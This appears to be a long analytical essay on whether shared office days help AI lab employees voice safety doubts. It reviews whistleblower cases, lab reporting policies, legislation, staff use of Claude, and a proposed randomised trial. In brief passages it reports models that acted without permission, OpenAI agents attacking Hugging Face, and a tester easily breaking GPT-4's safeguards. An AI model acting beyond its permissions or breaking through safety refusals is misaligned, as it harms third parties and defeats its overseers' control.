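About two dozen testers shared a Slack channel, where OpenAI gave them little guidance and no feedback on their reports. OpenAI then gave them a version of the model that it expected to refuse forbidden requests. Labenz, one of the testers, found the safeguards trivially easy to break. He asked his contacts at OpenAI whether anyone was worried but couldn't get an answer. He thinks they had been told to collect reports and share nothing.

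Labenz wasn't sure how serious the problem was, so he described it to friends in AI safety, and one of them suggested going to OpenAI's board. A board member told him they were confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which suggested that they hadn't tried the model. OpenAI soon removed Labenz from the programme, saying he had talked to people outside the company.

This is one person's account, but Labenz took nearly every step that the engineer who doubts the filter would have to take, apparently without an office. He couldn't check his doubt with a peer on Slack, so he went to friends, and he lost his access as a result. An employee with a trusted colleague nearby might have checked the same doubt without breaking any rule, unless the colleague had the same instructions as the staff on Slack. Labenz also had less to lose than an employee, because his income didn't depend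 on OpenAI. He gives the company substantial credit for improving its outside testing since then.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises of secrecy and non-disparagement or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that signing would in effect have stopped them from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts.

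Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That was 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned insiders. Kokotajlo first told the story in writing, on the online forum LessWrong. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

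Hirschman treated leaving an organization and complaining about it as alternatives. Kokotajlo did both, although OpenAI's exit terms carried a financial penalty for staff who left and criticized the company. Friendlier colleagues couldn't have changed that penalty, but they might have told him whether others had signed the terms.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. In March, Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, had described a government-commissioned report that found significant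 concern about safety among workers at leading labs.

### What insiders know about official routes

By 2025, AIWI had spoken to about 170 researchers who study AI governance and to some insiders at the labs. It was also running an anonymous survey of lab staff. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in the Cognitive Revolution interview:

- 55% worked at companies that said they had a whistleblowing policy but didn't know that it existed.
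- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.
- More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that a government would understand a report and act on it.

The great majority of respondents had received no training on the subject. Some were unsure whether they could take a concern to the board. One expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than being fired, though AIWI had rephrased this respondent's words.

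Koch didn't give the number of respondents, so the 55% figure could be very imprecise. If 20 people answered, 55% is 11 of them, and even with a random sample the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The sample wasn't random, because AIWI sent survey links through its own network as well as making a public call. People who know a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried, but they should also know more than most about official routes, so the average employee may know even less.

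The difficulty of judging risk is the barrier to speaking up that is most relevant to unplanned contact. Koch said that a fairly senior person in one lab's safety function had rated it as an extremely high barrier, while more junior staff often rated it lower. Talking privately with a knowledgeable colleague is an obvious remedy. In the engineer's case, the test's author might be able to explain in ten seconds why the filter was on.

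But staff at a lab can't always ask a colleague about a concern, because some work is confidential. Labenz recalled a former OpenAI employee writing that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on. Labenz also recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing an open culture in which key matters were still need-to-know. People who sit together but work on different projects may therefore be unable to discuss what worries them. AIWI offers an alternative called Third Opinion, which finds outside experts to answer an insider's question anonymously, if the insider can ask it without revealing confidential information.

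Koch also noted that insiders rarely see themselves as whistleblowers at first. They disagree with a manager and go one level up, which feels like ordinary work. He described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct and later reached a settlement. Koch considered the person lucky that a good friend put them in touch with a lawyer who happened to know whistleblowing law, and that their emails contained the word "fraud", which helped bring them under legal protection.

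AIWI launched another survey in 2026, designed with Coventry University. AIWI says any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The survey covers awareness of concerns, how people evaluate them, barriers to speaking up, and the channels people use. It includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer, to filter out impostors. AIWI doesn't list office attendance among the topics, so the results might not show whether attendance affects speaking up. The survey was still recruiting in June 2026, and AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results. Apart from the percentages that Koch gave in 2025, there seem to be no survey data on what stops staff at these labs from speaking up.

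Surveys of wider groups are a poor substitute for evidence from lab staff. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The question covered worries about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about a doubtful sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than lab staff. Asked why they had kept quiet, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. If lab staff have the same reasons, unplanned contact with colleagues won't remove them.

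The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a 2026 study that found workplace culture prevented engineers from acting on the risks they saw. These engineers may not have worked at AI labs. The researchers plan a larger survey.

### Official channels on paper

OpenAI set up a 24-hour anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became news. In January 2026 it published a revised Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can go to their manager, human resources, compliance or legal, or use the anonymous line. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general (OpenAI, 2026). It forbids revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

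The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, asked companies about their whistleblowing policies in 2025. The table shows some of their answers.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Not then, but it expected to share more soon | Said yes, citing Google's code of conduct; other policies are internal | No |
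| Does it cover credible safety concerns that break no specific policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it cover misleading outsiders about AI capabilities? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but it specifies no technical protection |
| Does it protect disclosure outside the company? | Broadly | Broadly | Broadly | Only to a regulator |

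All four said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain, which would help an engineer who may be misreading the settings. xAI's policy covered only breaches of laws and regulations, so it might not cover her concern. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer.

The companies reported on themselves, so their answers can make them look better than they are. When asked about regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose "full" protection, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies. OpenAI also acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could affect some kinds of public disclosure.

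Official channels are also slow. OpenAI and xAI said they had no specific deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Even the strictest option on the questionnaire allowed a company seven days to acknowledge one. If the engineer filed a report on Tuesday evening, her lab could release the model, acknowledge her report five days later, and still meet that deadline. She needs to reach someone who can act quickly, in person or by phone.

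Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for giving few details of its protections. It also pointed out that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company in a dispute. Anthropic was then about to publish its own policy, and The Information later described OpenAI's revision as following similar steps by Anthropic. Koch wants companies to also publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Such figures would let a worried employee see whether reporting changes anything. Sherf and colleagues found that employees' belief that they can change things is closely related to how much they speak up.

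Companies could undermine these channels by searching employees' written messages. Citing press reports from February 2026, AIWI says that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and work out who had seen the information. Security is also one of the teams that handle reports of possible violations under OpenAI's policy. An employee who knows this might prefer to raise a doubt in a corridor, which leaves no message to search, but she would then lack the kind of record that helped the Google employee.

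### Protection in California and the EU

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers. According to another Future of Life Institute document, it covers both reports that a company has broken the law's requirements and disclosures of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. It defines "employee" more narrowly than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and Transformer reports that it also sets a higher bar for what people can disclose. A hunch about a filter may well be too uncertain to count as a specific, substantial danger, but a confirmed flaw in a test of dangerous biology might qualify.

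The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. In 2025, Koch expected it to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. He said the directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to respond in time or there is reason to fear collusion, whereas people who go public in the US have almost no protection. The EU launched a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025. Its code of practice for AI companies lists reminding staff about whistleblower protection every year as an example of a healthy risk culture. If companies follow that example, more staff should know that a whistleblower policy exists.

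The US still had no federal whistleblower protection specific to AI in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the bills before it. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because those protections could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53.

These laws are designed for someone who reports a danger or a breach. They do little for a new hire who fears that a naive question will make her look incompetent or that a delay will count against her in her next review.

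### Dissent and dismissals in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this in itself discourages the people who remain from speaking up. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that some safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February.

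On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could control the pace of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later counted 1,324.

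Signing was not always an act of defiance. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee takes much less risk by signing alongside the boss than by telling the boss that a release isn't ready.

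On 7 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what the departing researcher said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan also reports that, partly in response to such growing concern, OpenAI and Anthropic had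 taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission.

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They were the researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had been posting about AI safety. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

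The dispute is about contact with outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article that takes the researchers' side, reports that Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. The evaluator was investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a library of AI models, in July. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny going beyond their jobs.

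On 8 October, the three fired safety researchers published a letter addressed to OpenAI's safety committees, among others. They wrote that the company's communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It also sent staff an internal memo, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

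Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what information the three shared. Both accounts fit a workplace where staff may criticise the company on social media but risk their jobs if they discuss its systems with outside experts. Labenz described much the same boundary in 2022. If staff can't check a doubt with outside experts, they depend more on colleagues, which would make easy conversations at work more valuable.

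For *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), Axios spoke in November to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several lab employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned a delay to the training of a recent model. Neither reply shows whether anyone had raised these fears with the executives before speaking to a journalist.

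### Who heard each concern, and how

The published accounts of these cases don't show whether people were in the office or at home when they raised their concerns. Labenz comes closest to an exception, since he was an outside tester who dealt with OpenAI through Slack.

| Case | Medium | Listener | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labenz, 2022 | Slack, then direct contact | OpenAI staff, friends, a board member | OpenAI removed him from the testing programme |
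| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Refusal to sign, then forum posts | OpenAI, then the public | OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Open letter | AI companies and the public | Helped put whistleblower protection on the agenda |
| Safety executive, January 2026 | Internal objections, medium unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI dismissed her and denied any connection |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Open letter | US government | Executives signed too |
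| Coxon, September 2026 | Social media post | The public and other researchers | Colleagues publicly backed some of his claims |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, autumn 2026 | Social media posts, then an open letter | The public, then OpenAI's safety committees | OpenAI had dismissed them before the letter and defended its decision |
| Sources in the Axios article, November 2026 | Conversations with a journalist | The public | Companies pointed to new safety requirements and a delay |

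AIWI has also collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. In one, from April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. They also said it had tested earlier versions of the models, not the ones it released, a concern similar to the engineer's about the filter. AIWI didn't ask the companies to corroborate any of these accounts.

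In nearly all of these cases, the concern became public or the person lost a job or position, which is how outsiders learn about such cases. A researcher who persuaded her manager to rerun a test would not appear in the table. The sources also overlap, because Koch founded AIWI, gave the podcast interview and co-wrote two of the articles. He campaigns for stronger protection and hears mainly from people who feel they need it.

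### Whether dissent needed an office

Much of the dissent since 2024 has been written, public and signed. Coxon published a post, which didn't require a chance meeting, and his colleagues replied in posts of their own. More than 1,000 people at rival companies signed one statement, and their willingness to sign doesn't seem to have depended on everyone sharing a building. The developers and students who were wary of posting in a team channel would presumably find a public accusation far harder, but some lab researchers have made one under their own names.

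They are an unusual group, though, with leverage that the engineer, four months into her job, does not have. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers whose skills are so scarce that pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs also let them post fairly freely. After some researchers openly criticised a political group that favours AI development, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Employees say they also helped to make the company more open to regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson called internal debate "a good thing" but said the company's technology ultimately drove its policy positions.

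The form of a public statement also gives little evidence of the conversations before it. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect staff to spend some time in the office, so many signatories had probably talked to colleagues in person as well as online. In all six cases of named whistleblowers that AIWI examined, the whistleblowers tried internal channels first. Only one case comes from a lab such as OpenAI, and the others come from companies such as Facebook and Tesla. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article has worked with many whistleblowers and says they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, before they try an official channel and then the press. These conversations could happen at a desk, in a private message or on a call, and they rarely leave a public trace.

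Chance meetings may have helped people organise. The petition had over 1,100 names on the day it appeared, so its organisers must have circulated it beforehand. Roghanizad and Bohns found that people agree to requests more readily in person, so a hesitant employee might have signed after a colleague brought it up at lunch. But the organisers could also have reached hundreds of people in a minute with a link in a group chat. None of the published accounts describes how they gathered the names, so any role for the office is a guess.

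Warning publicly about AI in general is also different from criticising a particular test. When Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, he expressed a fear that many of his colleagues and some executives share, and he didn't criticise any colleague's work. Staff at a lab could discuss extinction openly on social media and still keep quiet about a friend's faulty work two days before a launch.

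The public record can reveal little about such doubts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab's staff have 1,000 small doubts in a year and keep 300 to themselves. If shared office days cut the 300 to 200, staff would tell somebody about another 100 doubts, and one of those might concern a test as important as the engineer's. The lab might still have one public resignation and one open letter that year, the same as before.

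Dismissals could also change how office contact affects speaking up, because colleagues pass on stories about punished dissenters, as Morrison and Milliken argued. OpenAI's staff have heard two incompatible explanations for the October firings. If most of them believe the company, talking about the firings could reassure the rest, but if most believe the three researchers, more time together could make a new hire more cautious about raising concerns, even though she finds it easier to start a conversation.

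## Whether findings from other workplaces carry over to AI labs, and how to test it

There is almost no public record of the small doubts that lab staff share or keep to themselves, so estimates of how office contact affects whether staff share them have to come from other workplaces. AI labs differ from a Norwegian software company or an online retailer in at least seven ways that could matter. In the table, "evidence" means researchers measured something relevant elsewhere, and "inference" means reasoning from what outsiders know about labs.

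| Difference | Likely effect on how much unplanned contact helps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid hiring | Helps more with questions; could go either way for warnings | Evidence |
| Secrecy between teams | Helps less across teams, perhaps more within them | Inference |
| Large equity stakes | Helps less with warnings that could cost someone a job | Inference |
| Scarce researchers with bargaining power | Helps them less, but may help juniors who sit near them | Inference |
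| Staff who joined because of safety | Unclear | Inference from a survey elsewhere |
| Written debate as the norm | Helps less | Evidence for questions, inference for warnings |
| Uncertain future harm | Helps more with checking a doubt, less with getting action | Inference, with some support from accident inquiries |

### New hires

Office contact may help more at a lab with many new hires, because new engineers at the online retailer were among those who gained the most code feedback from sitting near their teams. OpenAI roughly tripled in size during French-Owen's year there. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

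But newcomers may start out feeling safer than everyone else. *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, by Edmondson, Kerrissey and Bransby, tracked psychological safety over time, using data from more than 10,000 healthcare workers, according to Psych Safety's summary. People in their first year felt safer than longer-serving colleagues, then lost that advantage. Roberto (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that newcomers "waited years" to return to their starting level. The engineer who doubts the filter is four months into her job, so she might find it easier to speak up now than in two years.

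Getting to know the workplace could even make her more cautious. Psych Safety's *Exploring Newcomer Voice and Silence Dynamics* describes a study in which newcomers gave more warnings over time, but the increase was smaller among those who had settled in best. The researchers think these newcomers had learned the risks of challenging people. If lunches with colleagues help the engineer fit in, she could ask more questions but give fewer warnings.

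Halvorsen (2026), in *Years together don't make speaking up easier*, reports Norwegian research that found working together for years doesn't automatically make people more willing to speak up. The article gives the example of a team that nods along with the boss at the Monday meeting and then grumbles by the coffee machine. The team has plenty of unplanned contact, but its complaints don't reach the boss.

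### Secrecy, money and mission

Secrecy probably makes chance meetings between teams less useful. Two people who each know half of a problem can't combine what they know over lunch if neither is allowed to describe their work. We can learn little about this from the Microsoft study of contact between groups, because it excluded teams that handle particularly sensitive data. Within a team, secrecy could make contact more valuable, since an engineer who isn't allowed to consult outside experts can ask only her teammates.

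Equity stakes increase how much staff could lose by annoying people who can dismiss them. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if the lab dismissed her, and she thinks warning a director carries a 2% risk of dismissal. Her expected loss is then $40,000. Friendly colleagues might lower her estimate of the risk to 0.2%, or raise it to 10%, but they can't change the value of the shares. The shares also give her a reason to prevent a disastrous release, but she alone would bear the risk of speaking up, while all shareholders would share the benefit.

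Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, also provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock has no economic rights and carries votes only on limited matters, so it doesn't add to the financial pressure or let the engineer stop a release.

Researchers who could easily get a job at a rival lab have less to fear from speaking up, so office contact can do less to reduce their fear. Some of them criticised their employers openly in 2026. A new hire lacks that security, but a sought-after colleague might be able to raise concerns for her. If she tells him that a test looks wrong and he agrees, he can take the doubt to a director at much less risk than she can. Contact between junior and senior staff may therefore be more useful at a lab than at a company where everyone is equally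 easy to replace.

It is harder to say what happens when people join a lab because they care about safety. A strong sense of mission may lead them to suggest plenty of ideas, but if Liang and colleagues' findings hold at labs, it won't make up for a team that punishes bad news. A shared mission could also make people less careful, because each may assume that equally committed colleagues have already checked a test.

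An office day differs less from a day at home when staff debate mostly in writing. Some simple questions at Trip.com moved into chat even on office days, and labs that rely on Slack may have moved more of their discussion there. But staff may still save warnings for private, spoken conversations.

Many concerns at labs are also about harm that may never happen. A pilot can check the airspeed, but nobody can check whether a model will help someone make a weapon next year. Talking to a knowledgeable colleague is more useful when the danger is hard to judge, though such colleagues can be wrong, as the Boeing analysts were when they reassured Rodney Rocha about Columbia. Getting a manager to act is harder, because staff can't prove that the harm would occur. They may also wait years to learn whether a warning was right, so they get few chances to see that speaking up works.

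### Asking Claude before a colleague

AI labs were also among the first workplaces where staff could ask an AI most of their questions. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Staff now went first to Claude, the company's AI model, with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said they now asked Claude 80% to 90% of their questions. Some reported fewer chances for mentoring, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster.

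Asking Claude instead of a colleague could reduce unplanned contact even in a full office. Before Claude, the engineer might have asked her neighbour what an odd line in the log meant. The neighbour might have called over someone from the product team, who would have mentioned that the filter won't ship. If she types the question instead, nobody overhears it or learns that she is looking at the test. Claude may explain the filter well without knowing what the product team decided last week. According to TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*, a chatbot's answer lacks the social and organisational knowledge that a colleague would add.

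Colleagues may still get as many questions as before even if most questions now go to Claude, because the total may have risen. The employee who sent 80% to 90% of questions to Claude was also asking "way more questions" overall. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a day and now asks 50 in total, with 80% going to Claude, colleagues still get ten. At 90%, the total would have to reach 100 for colleagues to still get ten.

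About half of the staff reported that collaboration in their team hadn't changed. One said that Claude had reduced their dependence on the team by 80%, but that the last 20% was "crucial and I go and talk to them". A doubt about a dangerous test may well be part of that 20%, but people may find it harder to raise if they no longer have small conversations with their team.

The evidence has clear limits. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had staff enter their names at the start, so their answers were not anonymous. It had no questions about colleagues, office attendance or raising concerns, so the findings about colleagues come from the interviews. Anthropic recruited 68 respondents through Slack posts and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, then interviewed the first 53 who responded. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The data are from August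 2025, and the models can do much more now, so the shift may have gone further.

### Evidence from other firms in 2026

Other office workers also report asking AI instead of colleagues. In a survey of just over 1,000 US desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers, 83% said AI took the place of a teammate when they needed quick information, and 49% said teammates came to them less because those teammates asked AI first (SmarterArticles, *AI at Work*, 2026). *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that trust and coordination were at least 20% lower where people asked AI instead of a colleague. Cisco found that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did (*AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive*, 2026). However, the distrust may have come first, because people who already distrust their teammates may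 prefer to ask AI.

Convenience seems to matter more than the quality of the answers when people turn to AI instead of colleagues. Developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) said they turned to AI for feedback more quickly than to teammates, but didn't rate its feedback as more helpful. The University of Amsterdam's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a survey of more than 400 newcomers, in which AI served as a safe alternative for those who feared looking incompetent. People with that fear were supposed to benefit most from being able to easily ask a colleague at the next desk.

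An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI and to rate how likely they were to seek and use a colleague's feedback. AI lowered the ratings by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. For tasks where people wanted a colleague to confirm their own view, which are closest to the engineer's check, the drop was 0.17 points and could easily have been due to chance. The study measured intentions about imaginary tasks, none of which involved reporting a danger.

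In the same experiment, people who used AI privately gave ratings about 0.31 points lower than those who used it in a workspace that colleagues could see. A lab could copy the visible workspace by letting teammates read each other's questions to Claude, so that the product team might notice the engineer asking about the filter. But a new hire who asks Claude instead of a colleague for fear of looking foolish might then stop asking altogether.

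The largest study, *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks* (Rizzo, 2026), suggests the opposite. It followed more than 12,000 workers for 13 months while their organisation introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant in stages. People who used Copilot spent more time collaborating and dealt with more colleagues, perhaps because somebody has to check what the AI produces. They also concentrated more of their collaboration on people with whom they already had a strong working history. New hires have no such history, so they could be left out even while contact increases overall. The data can't show whether anyone used the extra contact to raise a concern.

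AI could also change conversations that still take place. In an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, 33 small groups of students discussed a mountain rescue by chat, 16 of them with an AI teammate. The people in those 16 groups responded less to each other and felt less belonging, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). If AI agents post in a lab's release channel, staff might more easily overlook a new hire's hesitant question.

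In the Axios article *AI is making the workplace lonelier*, an executive at the consulting firm KPMG said she hadn't seen data showing less contact on "the things that matter". None of these studies counted warnings, so they can't show whether she is right. A trial at a lab should therefore record whether people asked an AI model before they told a colleague.

### A trial of shared office days

A lab could randomly assign some teams to come in on the same days as their teammates and let people in the other teams choose their own days. Both groups should spend the same amount of time in the office, so that the effect of being in with colleagues isn't confused with the effect of being in more often. Under a 25% rule, for example, everyone would come in on five days in every four weeks.

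A trial comparing teams that coordinate their office days with teams that choose freely would reveal more at a lab that requires few office days, because coordinating there makes the biggest difference to how often colleagues overlap. The lab could pair teams of similar size that do similar work and already overlap about equally, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair coordinates. Some of the other teams might coordinate anyway, as teams at Trip.com did, so the lab could use badge records to measure how much each team overlapped.

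Researchers should compare teams by the schedule they were randomly assigned, even if some don't follow it. Teams that stick to their schedule may also be better at listening, so dropping teams that don't would bring back the bias that random assignment removes.

Shared days also make it easier to hold scheduled meetings in person. The lab could separate the effects of chance and scheduled contact by adding a third group, whose members choose their own days but have a regular in-person one-to-one with their manager.

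### What to count

The trial needs more than a total, because a concern can reach a friend on Monday and a manager on Friday, after the release.

| Measure | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | Number per person per quarter, with ideas counted separately | People may notice more faults when they talk more |
| Concerns withheld | Doubts that staff say they kept to themselves | Someone who fears her manager may not trust the survey |
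| How early | Days from noticing a problem to telling someone who could act | Concerns that nobody raises have no delay to measure |
| To whom | Colleague, manager, formal channel or outsider | A colleague may pass the concern on later |
| Response | Rejected, ignored, agreed with or acted on | Speaker and listener may remember it differently |

Researchers should compare the proportion of noticed faults that staff have raised by each day, because the average delay leaves out faults that staff never raise. In an invented example, staff in each group notice ten faults. The free-choice group raises four after one day and never mentions the other six. The shared-days group raises four after one day and another four after five days. The shared-days group appears slower, with an average delay of three days compared with one, even though it raised twice as many faults within a week.

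The lab could also plant harmless faults, such as a wrong setting in a practice test, and measure how long reports of them take to reach a manager. The researchers would then know how many faults there were to find, which they can't know for real ones. Staff would need to agree to this in advance, and the lab would have to make sure nobody dismissed a real fault as a drill.

### Keeping the trial from silencing people

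Employees who worry about surveillance may see a count of safety concerns as a list of troublemakers. An outside university could hold the answers, under a contract that bars the lab from asking for them. Each participant could make up a private code, which would let researchers link that person's answers over time without knowing their name. Results for a single team of eight should not be published, since colleagues could often guess who had objected.

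If someone writes anonymously that a dangerous model is about to be released, the researchers can't ask them for details, but they can't ethically keep the answer to themselves either. The researchers should tell all participants at the start which answers they will pass on, and put a direct link to the lab's reporting line on every form.

For the question about withheld concerns, researchers could use a technique called randomised response. Each person secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" if it shows a one, and otherwise tells the truth. A "yes" then proves nothing about anyone. If *t* is the true share who kept quiet, the expected share of "yes" answers is

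1/6 + (5/6) × *t*

If 25% say yes, *t* is 10%. The die protects respondents but adds noise. At a true share of 10%, the survey would need three times as many people to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

Frequent questions could also change behaviour, since a weekly form might remind people to speak up or make them worry about being watched. To check, the lab could send the weekly form to a random half of the teams in each group and only a final survey to the rest. If the teams that got the weekly form raised fewer concerns through the lab's ordinary channels, the form would be the likely cause.

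Effects can also spread between teams. If one team builds a model and another tests it, assigning them to different schedules could keep them apart. A warning from one team could also change how a shared director treats the other. The lab could assign groups of teams that work together to the same schedule, which reduces this problem but requires more people.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect has to be about 2.80 times its standard error, the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The New Zealand diary study estimated a gap in voice of 0.17 points between office and remote days, with a standard error of about 0.09, from 404 person-days. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so a repeat would need

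404 × (2.80 × 0.09 / 0.17)² ≈ 890 person-days

At the original rate of about eight usable days each, that would take 110 people two weeks. If the true gap is 0.17, the original study had slightly less than an even chance of finding it statistically significant. The calculation assumes that answers vary as much as they did in New Zealand, that the mix of office and remote days is similar, and that the gap is about the same for everyone. If the true gap is half as large, the new study would need four times as many days, or about 3,550.

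A diary of this kind would be cheap, but the trial has to count concerns. Suppose people raise 0.5 concerns each per quarter in one group and 0.4 in the other. Both figures are invented, since no lab seems to have published a real one. If concerns arise independently at a steady rate, their variance equals their average (a Poisson distribution), and each group needs

*n* = 2.80² × (0.5 + 0.4) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 706 person-quarters

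One person taking part for three months supplies one person-quarter. But teammates share a manager and a climate, so eight people from one team tell us less than eight from different teams. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical behaviour. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35

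That makes about 950 person-quarters per group, or roughly 120 teams. A one-quarter trial with two groups would involve about 1,900 people, over a third of Anthropic's workforce in September 2026. The next table shows the number under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Person-quarters per group |
|---|---|
| Teammates are no more alike than strangers | 706 |
| Teams of eight, correlation of 0.05 | About 950 |
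| Clusters of three such teams share a schedule, same correlation | About 1,520 |
| Teams of eight, but half the effect disappears because people ignore the schedule | About 4,020 |
| Formal reports only, at 0.02 and 0.016 per person, ignoring teams | 17,640 |

The last row shows that formal reports can't be the main measure at a single lab. Even if all 5,300 of Anthropic's staff took part, the trial would last more than a year and a half, before allowing for similarities within teams. The other rows may be too optimistic. If a few outspoken people raise most of the concerns, the counts will vary more than the formula assumes. For example, if the variance equaled the average plus its square, the 706 would become about 1,030.

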